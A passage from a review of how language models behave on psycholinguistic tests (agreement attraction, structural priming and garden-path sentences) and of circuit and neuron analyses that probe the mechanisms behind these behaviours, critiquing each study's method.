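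Finally, the models may have learned attraction from people's mistakes. Wagers and colleagues found examples in edited writing, including "errors that classification software make". Models in the same family are trained on similar text, so copied errors could explain why they behave more alike than models from different families. The size of the effect is at least plausible. After "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly", a 5.0-bit preference for the correct verb makes the wrong one about 1/30 as probable. Published writing probably contains fewer errors than speech.

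Von der Malsburg and Padó did not measure how often such agreement errors occur in the training text. Even if they are common, attraction in models may not depend on them. "The posters were" is correct in most contexts, so a model that gives too much weight to recent words could produce attraction after learning only from correct sentences. Training two otherwise identical models, one on text with the agreement errors removed, would test whether attraction depends on those errors.

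### Models with limited memory

Researchers can test the role of memory more directly by building models that have less of it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which would amount to 144 memory searches at every word, whereas theories of human retrieval assume only one or two. In *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, Timkey and Linzen (2023) trained a recurrent network on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, giving it a single attention head so that it could perform only one search per word. Training the network to predict syntactic labels as well didn't change the pattern of attraction.

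They tested it on sentence beginnings that an earlier human experiment had used. "The drawer with the handle really cuts" makes little sense, but people are more willing to accept "The drawer with the knife really cuts". This is semantic attraction, because a knife is something that cuts. The experiment also included number errors, as in "The drawer with the handles really open", and combinations of the two. As a measure of retrieval, Timkey and Linzen calculated the subject's share of the attention given to the two nouns:

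relative attention = attention to subject / (attention to subject + attention to other noun)

When the subject receives a smaller share of attention, a reader should be more likely to miss the error. Both the attention measure and surprisal showed number attraction and semantic attraction, and the two effects added together as they do in people. But when there was no attractor, people correctly rejected 75–90% of the continuations, while the subject's share of attention was only 53–56%. The attention measure also underestimated semantic attraction relative to number attraction, although surprisal did not.

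The experiment doesn't show that a memory limit causes attraction, because GPT-2's surprisal had the same pattern. A single head is useful because its attention is easier to interpret. In GPT-2, one specialized head showed number attraction but no semantic attraction, and another showed the reverse, so neither gives a general measure of interference. All the test sentences contained an error and a prepositional phrase, so the results don't show whether a limited memory would help with relative clauses.

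Other work gives mixed support to the idea. In *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025), attention over syntactic structures predicted self-paced reading times better than attention over words, though each contributed separately to the prediction. This suggests that what a model stores may matter as well as how much. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, giving transformers a memory that fades improved their grammar but made their surprisal a worse predictor of reading times, so a more human-like memory doesn't guarantee more human-like behavior.

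### What an attraction error reveals

If changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" shifts a model's preference from "was" towards "were", the number of that noun affects the prediction, whether or not people make the same error. If the same happens with "marine" and "marines" in the relative clauses, the model can't be relying on the nearest noun alone.

A single wrong answer is much less informative, because several rules can produce it. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed agreement errors through the training of small Pythia models, which have 14 to 410 million parameters. They repeated the analysis on ten versions of each model with different random starting points. Accuracy averaged over all sentences rose fairly smoothly after an early plateau, but separate scores for each condition revealed three stages:

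- At the start, the models followed word frequency and almost always preferred "is" to "are", whatever the subject.
- Between roughly 128 and 512 training steps, they began to follow the preceding noun. They improved on plural subjects, except when a singular attractor followed, and became worse at singular subjects with plural attractors.
- After that, they improved in all conditions.

For most other verbs, early models preferred the plural form, because forms like "know" are more common than forms like "knows". An early model might therefore prefer "know" after "The athlete near the bikes" even if "bikes" had no influence. Only a comparison with "The athlete near the bike" can show whether the attractor matters. Michaelov and Arnett present their analysis as exploratory, but it shows how researchers can use a pattern of errors to identify a simple rule that an average score hides.

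Researchers can also vary the attractor to see which of its features matter. Turk and Neu (2026), in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, studied nouns whose form fits more than one grammatical role. In English, "gardens" could be a subject, but the possessive "elves'" could not. Changing "garden" to "gardens" in "The statue in the elves' garden" lowered GPT-2's surprisal at a wrong plural verb nearly four times as much as changing "elf's" to "elves'" in "The statue in the elf's gardens". People also make more agreement errors with attractors like "gardens".

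Russian offers a sharper test because the word *večerinki* can mean "of a party" or, as a subject, "parties". In a phrase meaning "the room for a party", where it is clearly singular, people still make more agreement errors with it than with the true plural, *večerinok*. A small Russian GPT model showed almost no difference between the two. Turk and Neu suggest that this mismatch arises because such models rely more on context and less on superficial resemblance than people do, though the result comes from only one model.

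Even a clear attraction effect doesn't show that a model treats the attractor as the subject. The attractor's number could influence the verb while the model still treats the key as the thing that is rusty. Researchers can test this by checking whether the words the model predicts after the verb describe a key or cabinets.

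## Structural priming as a test of shared representations

Structural priming tests whether a model handles two sentences the same way even when their words differ, whereas agreement attraction and garden paths show how it handles a single sentence.

The psychologist Kathryn Bock introduced the standard human experiment in 1986. A participant hears a sentence, called the prime, such as "A dog brought a bone to a girl", and then describes an unrelated picture. If the picture shows a woman handing a man a book, the two main options are the prepositional structure ("The woman gave the book to the man") and the double-object structure ("The woman gave the man the book"). People choose the prepositional structure more often after a prepositional prime. They are probably not imitating the prime deliberately, because people with amnesia show the effect even though they remember the primes poorly.

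Psycholinguists infer that the two sentences share an abstract representation, meaning one that isn't tied to particular words. The inference has three premises:

- The prime makes a later sentence with the same structure, known as the target, more likely.
- The prime and the target have nothing else in common that could explain this.
- One sentence can affect another in this way only if the speaker uses the same representation for both.

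Even in people, it is hard to be sure that two sentences share only their structure. In 1990, Bock and Loebell found that "The 747 was landing by the airport's control tower" makes people more likely to use passives such as "The 747 was radioed by the airport's control tower". The two sentences have similar phrase structure but very different meanings, so many researchers took this as strong evidence for abstract syntax. But all the primes contained "by", as the passives did, and the repeated word may have caused the effect.

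The two structures in Bock's picture task also order the roles differently. The double-object structure puts the recipient before the gift, and the prepositional structure puts the gift first. Other experiments have found that this order can carry over by itself. Priming therefore doesn't automatically show whether the "structure" that sentences share is a hierarchy of phrases, a sequence of word classes or an order of roles.

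### Measuring priming in a model

To test a language model, a researcher puts the prime before the target and measures the target's probability. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, defined the measure that most later studies use:

priming effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure)

The two primes have the same content, and each target is the same after both primes. For example, the primes could be "The teacher gave the student a book" and "The teacher gave a book to the student". The table gives invented surprisals for two targets.

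| Target | After "gave the student a book" | After "gave a book to the student" | Priming effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chef threw the pilot the apple | 38 bits | 41 bits | 3 bits |
| A chef threw the apple to the pilot | 36 bits | 34 bits | 2 bits |

The matching prime makes the double-object target 8 times more probable and the prepositional target 4 times more probable.

Both effects have to be positive. Suppose the prepositional target had a surprisal of only 33 bits after the double-object prime. Its priming effect would be 33 − 34 = −1 bit, so both targets would have lower surprisal after the double-object prime. A model could produce this result without representing any two sentences as having the same structure.

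This kind of priming leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the effect must come from the activations the prime produces. In 2019, Grusha Prasad and colleagues instead treated priming as learning. They fine-tuned networks on a few sentences with one structure, then measured how much perplexity fell on new sentences with the same structure and on sentences with a different one. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) credits this work with showing that LSTMs capture abstract features of language beyond individual words.

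Fine-tuning has the advantage that the model can't copy from the primes, because they are no longer in its input during the test. But perplexity can fall further on sentences that were difficult to begin with. Prasad and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and Sinclair and colleagues found that the correction's assumptions did not hold in their own experiments.

*The Persistence of Structural Priming* (Bock and Griffin, 2000) compares two explanations of human priming that resemble these two methods. Priming may occur because a recently used structure stays active for a short time, or because each sentence slightly retrains the system that produces language. People still show priming after ten unrelated sentences, which favors the learning explanation.

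### Priming in both directions

Sinclair and colleagues generated about 1.3 million prime-target pairs from templates, using 64 verbs and 119 nouns. They tested actives, passives and the two structures for giving, prepositional and double-object. GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, assigned the target a higher probability after the matching prime for 60.5% of active targets, 65.4% of prepositional ones, 72.1% of double-object ones and 81.0% of passives, where chance is 50%. Most of the other models showed some priming for most structures, but only GPT-2 Large and the larger GPT-2 XL had positive average effects for all four.

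In a further experiment on GPT-2 Large, placing three short sentences such as "You might come" between the prime and the target sharply reduced priming for the two dative structures, but priming stayed fairly high for actives and passives. In another on the same model, increasing the number of matching primes from one to five steadily strengthened priming for every structure.

Both experiments used a single prime with the other structure as the baseline, so the contexts also differed in length. Five sentences from the same template might make any similar target more likely, whatever its structure. Five primes with the other structure would have been a better baseline.

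Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, repeated the main test for the giving structures on GPT-2 Large and seven 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Only 26% to 38% of the items showed priming in both directions, depending on the model. The newer models favored double-object targets even more than GPT-2 did. People usually show priming for both structures, typically more for the prepositional one.

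Only part of this imbalance comes from the measure. The two targets in the table above both begin with "A chef threw the". If the double-object prime makes those words more likely, it raises the double-object score and lowers the prepositional score by the same amount. Jumelet and colleagues therefore rescored the targets from the first word that differs. For the chat version of Llama 2, the correlation between the two effects weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

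For some models and structures, a prime makes a matching target more likely on average, but not for most individual items.

A lack of priming is weak evidence that two sentences have separate representations. Sinclair and colleagues found no notable priming in two LSTMs trained on text with its sentences in random order. Carrying information from one sentence to the next would not have helped those networks predict their training text, however they represented each sentence. The same caution applies to *Analysis of the Neglect-Zero Effect in Large Language Models* (2026), which reasons that two kinds of inference share a mechanism if they prime each other and have different mechanisms if they don't.

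### Rare structures and surprising primes

In people, rarer structures usually produce stronger priming. Psychologists call this the inverse frequency effect and often take it as evidence that people learn from prediction errors, because there is more to correct after a surprising sentence. Jumelet and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where priming was stronger when the prime was more surprising and when its verb normally appears in the other structure. They argue that this rules out a mechanism that simply repeats what came before.

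The logarithm may contribute to the larger effects for rare structures. Suppose a matching prime always adds 10 percentage points to a structure's probability. A rare structure that rises from 10% to 20% gains 1 bit, while a common one that rises from 80% to 90% gains only 0.17 bits. The logarithm doesn't readily explain why a surprising prime has more influence than an ordinary one with the same structure, so that result is the better evidence against simple repetition.

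### Copying words

The main alternative to shared structure as an explanation of priming is that the model copies from its context. Many transformers contain induction heads, which are attention heads that detect a pattern earlier in the text and continue it. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) illustrates this with a prompt that pairs "Cat" with "Gato" and "Dog" with "Perro", which leads a model to complete "House" with "Casa". A model with such heads could predict "to" because the word appeared in a prepositional prime.

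The invented example above doesn't rule out word copying, because "to" appears in both the prepositional prime and the prepositional target. In Sinclair and colleagues' main set of pairs, the prime and target share no nouns or verbs, and their nouns and verbs aren't ones that people associate with each other. In the pairs about giving, the prime and target have no words in common. For example, if the prime contains "a" and "for", the target contains "the" and "to". GPT-2 Large still showed priming with these controls, so copying words can't be the whole explanation.

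Priming became much stronger, however, when Sinclair and colleagues allowed the prime and target to share words. Repeating only function words such as "the" and "to" had the largest effect for active and double-object targets. Jumelet and colleagues also found that shared prepositions and determiners were among the strongest predictors of priming.

Human priming, unlike a model's, doesn't depend on repeated function words. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) reports that repeating the verb strengthens priming in people but repeating the subject does not. An experiment that uses "to" in both the prime and the target may therefore be reasonable for people but misleading for a model.

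Priming in GPT-2 Large depends on meaning as well as structure. It was stronger when the prime and target contained related words. Nonsensical primes such as "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate" weakened it for passive and double-object targets and made it negative for active and prepositional targets. In people, nonsensical primes work about as well as ordinary ones.

### Copying a sequence of word classes

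A model could also copy the order of word classes. In "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", the verb is followed by a determiner, a noun and a preposition. After "The professor sent the tea", the model could match the verb, determiner and noun to the same sequence in the earlier sentence and predict another preposition. This would involve some abstraction, since the words are different, but the model wouldn't need to represent "the tea" as a phrase.

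Sinclair and colleagues tested whether priming depends only on the sequence of word classes by expanding one noun phrase in the prime, the target or both, as in "the awful tea from Spain". The longer phrase changes that sequence, but a model that represents phrases should treat it as equivalent to "the tea". The priming effects stayed positive in every case, though several became smaller. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that the model represents some hierarchical structure as well as sequences.

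This control is weaker than it looks because the longer phrase could be the subject. "A pilot from Cuba bought a pie for an attorney" has the same word classes as the original from the verb onward, the part that matters for this choice. A stricter analysis would include only sentences with a longer phrase after the verb.

Some evidence also suggests that models rely on sequence more than roles. At the noun after "threw the", a model could already predict a gift or a recipient, and people show priming at that point. Jumelet and colleagues found no balanced effect there when the sentences had no words in common. The most consistent effects came one word later, where a preposition or a determiner reveals the structure.

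### Priming across languages

Copying words is much harder when the prime is in another language. Bilingual people show priming from one language to the other, and researchers have found the same in multilingual language models, which showed priming in every test within a single language and in most tests across languages. *Towards Human Cognition* cites a 2024 finding that transformers show stronger cross-language priming than recurrent networks.

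These results are good evidence that a model's languages share some representation that affects its predictions, but they don't show that the representation is hierarchical. If two languages put their word classes in the same order, a model could just copy that order. It could also represent "to" and its translation in nearly the same way, and carry over the preposition instead of the structure. Language pairs that express the same structure with different word orders would be a stricter test.

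### Priming in generated text

A prime could make a sentence several times more probable without changing what a model usually writes. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) tested this by letting seven models complete sentences freely. The models, from the Phi, Gemma, EuroLLM and Qwen families, had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and no chatbot training.

Each prompt contained a prime and the beginning of a new sentence, such as "The student sent the". The model then wrote a continuation, and a trained classifier labeled the completed sentence as prepositional, double-object or neither. In the related condition, the new sentence began with a person mentioned in the prime, as in "The princess gave a book to the man. The man sent the". The table shows the rates averaged across the seven models.

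| What came before the new sentence | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| A sentence with neither structure | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| An unrelated prime with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| An unrelated prime with the same structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |
| A related prime with the same structure | 33.3% | 21.2% |

The third row is the most important baseline. Double-object primes more than doubled the rate of prepositional completions, presumably because any sentence about giving makes a model more likely to write about giving. The effect of structure is the further increase from the third row to the fourth, which is 7.4 percentage points for prepositional completions and 4.7 points for double-object ones. Both increases were statistically significant in every model.

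The prepositional structure gained more percentage points, but the double-object rate roughly doubled while the prepositional rate grew by only about a third. Pucci and colleagues connect the larger relative increase to the inverse frequency effect. Which structure gained more therefore depends on the scale, and the logarithmic measure from the earlier studies captures only relative increases.

Related primes had a much larger effect on double-object completions than on prepositional ones. They significantly increased double-object completions in all seven models and prepositional completions in six. However, the published comparison doesn't include related primes with the other structure, so a related prime may strengthen structural priming or may just make another sentence about giving more likely. The related sentences also repeat a noun, which makes the effect of a connected story hard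 to separate from that of a repeated word.

Completions that matched the prime's structure were also closer to it in wording and meaning. The table shows the averages for Phi-2. Similarity in meaning is the cosine between two sentence vectors, with a maximum of 1, and BLEU measures shared sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Phi-2 | Matching completions | Other completions |
|---|---|---|
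| Similarity in meaning, unrelated prime | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Similarity in meaning, related prime | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| BLEU, unrelated prime | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| BLEU, related prime | 10.1 | 5.1 |

The other models showed a similar pattern. Pucci and colleagues conclude that structural priming goes together with repetition of words and meaning, though they note that the evidence isn't causal.

Some of the overlap follows from how the completions were grouped. Most of the other completions weren't about giving, as in "A husband kept the juice and drank it". A sentence about giving is closer in meaning to a prime about giving, and a prepositional completion has to contain a word such as "to" or "for". Comparing prepositional with double-object completions after the same prime would be more informative.

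Pucci and colleagues also used length to check whether the models had copied the prime's sequence of word classes. About 70% of the completions that matched the prime's structure were longer than the prime, which they take as evidence against copying. But a model could copy the whole sequence and then keep writing. Matching completions were also far more likely than the others to be exactly as long as the prime (37% compared with 5% for double-object primes, and 26% compared with 9% for prepositional ones). This could be a sign of copying, or it could reflect how short a basic sentence about giving is. Comparing the word classes themselves would be a better test.

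The classifier's labels add some uncertainty. On a hand-labeled sample from three models, it was right 86–90% of the time overall, but only 50–72% of the sentences it labeled as prepositional really were. In the hand-labeled data, unrelated primes produced one significant increase, in Phi-2's prepositional completions, which rose from 6% with no prime to 22%. With only 100 completions per condition, a real increase of a few points could easily go undetected. The hand-labeled sample also had no results for primes with the other structure, so the most important comparison in the study depends entirely on the classifier.

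### Moving the effect of a prime

If priming comes from a state inside the model, transferring that state should produce priming without a prime. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, tried this with three Llama models and report detailed results for Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers. The experiment had three steps:

- They gave the model several sentences with the same verb and structure, and recorded its activation at the verb of the last sentence.
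- They averaged the activations from ten such contexts into one vector.
- They added the vector to the model's activation at a different verb, in a sentence with nothing before it.

They then compared the probabilities of the prepositional and double-object versions of the new sentence. At layer 10, vectors from both structures often shifted these probabilities in the same direction. From layer 15 onward, prepositional vectors made the prepositional version more likely for all 22 verbs, and double-object vectors made it less likely.

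This is the strongest evidence that models represent something common to sentences with different words. The new sentence had no earlier text to copy from, and the effect didn't depend on repeating the verb. But the vector might still encode something as simple as "expect a preposition after the next noun", so we can't tell from this result whether the model represents a hierarchy or a sequence.

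The researchers also found a direction in the activations that tracked how strongly each verb favors one structure. When they reversed a verb's value along that direction, the verb's influence on the new sentence also reversed. When they gave every verb the same extreme value, the differences between verbs disappeared. The model therefore uses this information when it chooses a structure.

However, the unedited vectors did not reproduce the inverse frequency effect. With ordinary primes, a prepositional sentence produces stronger priming when its verb normally prefers the double-object structure. With the vectors, such verbs primed the prepositional structure less than other verbs did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the vector captures something like short-lived activation, while the effect of surprise may need a process closer to learning.

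That explanation is plausible, but they recorded activations only at the verb, before the rest of the sentence revealed its structure. A signal about how surprising the structure was might appear later. The experiment also doesn't identify which attention heads produce the vector, so they could still be induction heads.

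## Do internal mechanisms confirm the behavioral conclusions?

Researchers can check a behavioral conclusion by changing a model's activations, for example by moving a prime's effect into a new sentence. For garden-path sentences, the most direct check is Hanna and Mueller's *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They analyzed Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, and repeated much of the work on Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion.

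### The behavioral contrast

Hanna and Mueller adapted 72 garden-path sentences, 24 for each of the three main constructions, and cut each one off before the disambiguating word, as in "After the politician signed the bill". They also wrote two unambiguous versions of each sentence by changing the verb. Replacing "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, makes "the bill" the object, while replacing it with "arrived", which can't take one, makes "the bill" the subject of the next clause.

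They then compared two possible next tokens. A comma fits the object reading, and "was" fits the subject reading:

m = P(comma) − P("was")

For the other two constructions, they used a period instead of a comma.

This measure shows which reading the model's predictions favor before any conflict arises, whereas a surprisal spike shows only that a later word was unexpected. Changing the verb shifted Pythia's predictions in the expected direction in all three constructions. With the ambiguous verb, Pythia favored the wrong reading of zero complements and reduced relatives but the right reading of sentential complements, which people find the easiest of the three. Hanna and Mueller left reduced relatives out of their later main analyses because neither token was very likely in those sentences.

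### Finding the features that matter

Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on Pythia. Each autoencoder represents the activations of one part of the model with 32,768 features, nearly all of which are zero for any given word.

The obvious way to find out whether a feature matters is to set it to zero and see how much m changes. That would take a separate run of the model for every feature, so they estimated the changes with attribution patching:

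estimated effect = a × ∂m/∂a

Here a is the feature's activation, and ∂m/∂a is the slope, or how fast m changes with a. The estimate is exact if m changes linearly with a. But suppose m rises by 0.3 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 2, the slope is zero, so the formula gives an effect of zero, although removing the feature would change m by 0.3. Hanna and Mueller therefore averaged the slope over several points between 0 and a. In this example, the average slope is about 0.15, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct effect of about 0.3.

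The basic formula can fail badly in real models. *RelP* (2025) proposes an alternative called relevance patching and compares both methods with exact activation patching in GPT-2 Large. For the outputs of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, the basic formula's estimates correlated at only 0.006 with the exact effects, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching. Averaging the slopes should help, but such estimates still need confirmation from real interventions.

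Hanna and Mueller kept the features with an estimated effect above 0.1. This gave circuits of 155 features for sentential complements and 65 for zero complements. They labeled every feature by hand, using the passages that activated it most strongly.

Most of the features were word detectors in the earliest layers. One of them responds only to "the", which is equally compatible with both readings, yet it still influenced which reading the model favored. Features in later layers often had a clear grammatical role:

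- One activates where a subordinate clause could end, such as at "bill" if the politician signed the bill.
- Another activates on the subject of a sentential complement, such as "the song" in "The guitarist knew the song was too long".
- A third activates mainly on objects and on nouns in prepositional phrases.

Other features had no clear interpretation.

### Reversing the preferred reading

Hanna and Mueller tested the labels by changing the features while the model processed a sentence. In "After the politician signed the bill", they set the subject detectors at "bill" to a high value and the object detectors to zero. They also moved the end-of-clause signal from "bill" to "signed". Pythia then favored "was" over the comma. In sentential complements, the opposite changes made it favor the object reading. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The results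 also held on nearly 16,000 sentences from the Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark, which includes the original sentences.

This is good evidence for the main behavioral conclusion, that a model's predictions after an ambiguous phrase depend on whether it treats the noun as an object or a subject. But the random features are a fairly weak control, because most features are unrelated to the sentence. A better control would be features that affect the prediction just as strongly but have no grammatical role, such as the detector for "the".

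Large changes can also disrupt a model. In Gemma, the intervention on sentential complements raised the probability of a period from 0.000005 to 0.004 and lowered that of "was" to about one in a billion. This reversed the preference between the two tokens but left both unlikely. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that other continuations had probably become more likely than either.

### Evidence for two readings at once

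Surprisal can't show whether a model has committed to one reading or gives some weight to both. Hanna and Mueller found that features for both readings were active in Pythia on the same ambiguous sentences. More than half of the features for each reading were active, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. They also trained a classifier to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun from the model's activations, and it gave a moderate probability to both possible relations.

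These results favor weighted competition over full commitment, but each has a weakness. The classifier also gave some probability to the impossible reading in unambiguous sentences. The feature counts cover only ambiguous sentences, so they don't show whether features for the subject reading become less active when the verb is "rejected". If those features stayed equally active, we could learn little about ambiguity from their activity.

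### Answering questions with different features

Hanna and Mueller then asked whether a model uses the same features to answer questions about garden-path sentences. For example, "The boy fed the chicken smiled" is followed by "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Pythia answered at chance, so they used Gemma, which correctly answered 83% of questions about sentential complements and 71% of those about zero complements.

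Of all the features in either the circuit for the yes-or-no answers or the prediction circuit, 0% were in both for sentential complements and 0.2% for zero complements. The most influential features for the answers simply promoted "yes" or "no", and some of the "yes" features also responded to phrases such as "Of course". Changing the subject and object detectors had little effect on the accuracy of the answers.

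Zero-complement questions were a possible exception. When Hanna and Mueller removed features that support the correct reading of reduced relatives, accuracy on these questions fell from 71% to 60%. Removing features that support the wrong reading raised it from 71% to 79%. Both changes are in the direction we would expect if the answers depended partly on syntax, but each amounts to only four or five of 48 questions.

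The small overlap fits Ding's earlier behavioral finding that a model's wrong answers did not predict how strongly the first reading still influenced the next sentence. Both results are reasons not to treat a wrong answer as a measure of how the model processed the disambiguating word.

### Why the circuits are incomplete

Circuit faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behavior a circuit reproduces. Hanna and Mueller define it as follows:

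faithfulness = average of [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here, m is the difference between the two tokens' scores before softmax, and "nothing" means the model with all features set to zero. A perfect circuit scores 1. Pythia's circuit for sentential complements scored 0.20, so it reproduced only a fifth of the model's preference.

The circuit for zero complements had a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its preference was about three and a half times as large as the full model's. This can happen when a circuit leaves out features that reduce the preference. Suppose the full model has features that add 10 points in favor of the comma and others that subtract 8, for a total of 2. A circuit that keeps all of the first group but only 3 points of the second has a total of 7, so its faithfulness is 7/2 = 3.5. The average can also be misleading because the denominator is close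 to zero for any sentence on which the full model has almost no preference.

Even a score of 1 would not prove that a circuit is complete. If the full model's features contribute 10 points for the comma and 8 against, the total is 2. A circuit with 5 points for and 3 against has the same total, but it omits half of the influence for the comma and more than half of the influence against it.

Gemma's circuits scored only 0.07 and 0.23. Hanna and Mueller report that a score near 1 requires many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than 1,000 in Gemma, too many to label by hand. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the calculation includes every feature in the earliest layers, whether or not it was in the circuit.

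The low scores also weaken the finding about questions, because a 0.2% overlap between two circuits doesn't rule out a larger overlap among the features the circuits left out. The interventions are more reliable here, since they show directly that the known subject and object detectors contribute little to the answers.

Behavioral tests correctly identified which reading the model favored in each construction and showed that a model's predictions can be inconsistent with its answers to questions. They couldn't have shown that a detector for "the" influences the choice of reading, or that a model answers questions about syntax largely with features for "yes" and "no". Circuit analysis revealed both, but the circuits still account for only part of the behavior.

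### Circuits for agreement

Researchers have studied in more detail how language models produce subject-verb agreement. Matthew Finlayson and colleagues published an early causal analysis in 2021. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues developed the method that Hanna and Mueller used, which builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features, and applied it to agreement. Their test sentences range from "The parents are" to "The athlete that the managers like does".

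In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used these sentences to study Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. They built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead of learned features, and estimated each neuron's effect with relevance patching. A circuit of about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences. They also tested completeness by removing the circuit and keeping everything else. Almost none of the preference for the correct verb remained, so the other neurons could not compensate for the circuit's removal.

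The size of a circuit depends heavily on the units researchers choose. When Arora and colleagues used the outputs of the MLPs instead of the neurons inside them, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) summarizes earlier warnings that patching results also vary with the prompts and the measure of behavior. The 200 neurons are also only part of the mechanism. The test left attention heads, which move information between words, working normally, so the result doesn't explain how the subject's number reaches the verb.

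Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced grammatical number through Pythia-70M. They swapped feature values between sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", then measured how much the swap changed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Nearly all the noun features they found mark plurals, so singular is apparently the default in Pythia. Results were similar for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

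This fits the stronger effect of plural attractors in people and in most models. It also matches the assumption, in Wagers and colleagues' explanation of the human pattern, that only plural nouns carry a number feature.

However, the circuit suggests that Pythia's errors have a different cause, even though their pattern is similar to the human one. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister". But when the main subject is plural, a feature that promotes plural verbs is active on every word of the relative clause. This helps Pythia predict the main verb but interferes with the verb inside the clause. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from the last word before that verb, much of the interference disappeared. Cue-based retrieval assumes that a verb starts a search for its subject, but in Pythia the plural signal is already in place before the verb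 appears.

Solinsky and Pakhomov could not explain how attention picks out the subject, which is the step that attraction experiments are mainly about. They took one important attention head and removed 1,024 features, one at a time, from its query vector, which helps determine the words the head draws on. For about 11.0% of the features, removal more than halved the flow of plural information. The same was true of 11.6% of random vectors, so the features did no better than chance.

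Timkey and Linzen's test of four specialized attention heads in GPT-2 also leaves it unclear how the model finds the subject. Their measure is 1 if the model continues "The flower by the bed is" as it would continue "The flower is", and 0 if it continues it as it would continue "The bed is". GPT-2 averaged 0.72 when all four heads could attend only to the wrong noun, compared with 0.94 without this restriction.

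Timkey and Linzen also compared the four specialized heads with random sets of four heads. The random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, too often to conclude that the specialized heads play a distinct role. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, the figure was 3.5%, just low enough to suggest that they do. Timkey and Linzen think the information may also be available elsewhere in the model, or that the heads may have mattered more earlier in training.

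*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement mechanisms generalize across 29 languages in five model families. The researchers used prompts like "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she" and replaced the output of one attention head with its output from a prompt with a different pronoun. Across languages that mark agreement on the verb, the models tended to rely on heads in the same places, and those heads divided their attention in similar ways. English resembled these languages most closely in the third-person singular, where its verbs take an "-s".

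In these prompts, as in a grammar exercise, the pronoun comes right before the verb and there is no competing noun. Gidi and colleagues also kept only cases where the model gave the correct form, so their results do not show what causes attraction errors. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers locate a mechanism in one language and check whether intervening on it also works in another.

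### Neurons behind three psycholinguistic tasks

Researchers have also looked for the causes of behavior that has little to do with sentence structure. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, gave GPT-2 XL three tasks on which people show clear effects:

- People associate made-up words like "maluma" with round shapes and words like "takete" with spiky ones.
- They are more likely to take an unfamiliar name for a woman's if it ends in a vowel, as in "Pelcra" compared with "Pelcrad".
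- They expect "Gary scared Anna because" to continue with a reason about Gary, and "Gary feared Anna because" with one about Anna. Psycholinguists call this implicit causality.

The researchers used half the items in each task to find the 50 neurons that pushed the output most strongly towards the expected answer. They then removed these neurons or doubled their activations and tested the model on the other half. The table shows the difference between the pre-softmax scores of the expected answer and the alternative.

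| Task | Unchanged model | 50 neurons removed | 50 neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and shape | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.38 |
| Sound and gender | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| Implicit causality | 0.60 | 0.04 | 3.47 |

Removing 50 random neurons changed the gender and causality scores by at most 0.03. The implicit causality result is the most convincing because the original effect was highly significant and the intervention nearly eliminated it in new sentences. The original gender effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053), so it is unclear whether there was a real effect to explain.

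Duan and colleagues conclude that when GPT-2 XL lacks an ability, it also lacks neurons specialized for that ability. The shape task doesn't show this, since the model may have failed because it had to answer "A" or "B" instead of naming a shape. A search for neurons that favor the correct answer is also unlikely to find consistent ones when the model doesn't favor that answer.

The method also selects neurons that act directly on the output. These neurons could be passing on a result that other parts of the model have already computed. The experiment therefore identifies neurons that matter for implicit causality but doesn't explain how the model gets from "scared" to "he".

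### Similar probabilities, different routes

GPT-2 and Pythia-160M produced nearly the same final probabilities, even though the probabilities developed differently from layer to layer. In a second experiment, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues took about 2,400 sentence beginnings from ordinary texts and counted how many of each layer's top ten predictions were real words. They obtained these predictions with the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to its earlier layers.

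| Model | Real words among the top ten predictions |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Very few at first, then a rapid rise that levels off around layer 10 of 13 |
| GPT-2 | Fairly many throughout, with a dip just before the last layer |
| RoBERTa | Many at first, few in the middle layers, many at the end |

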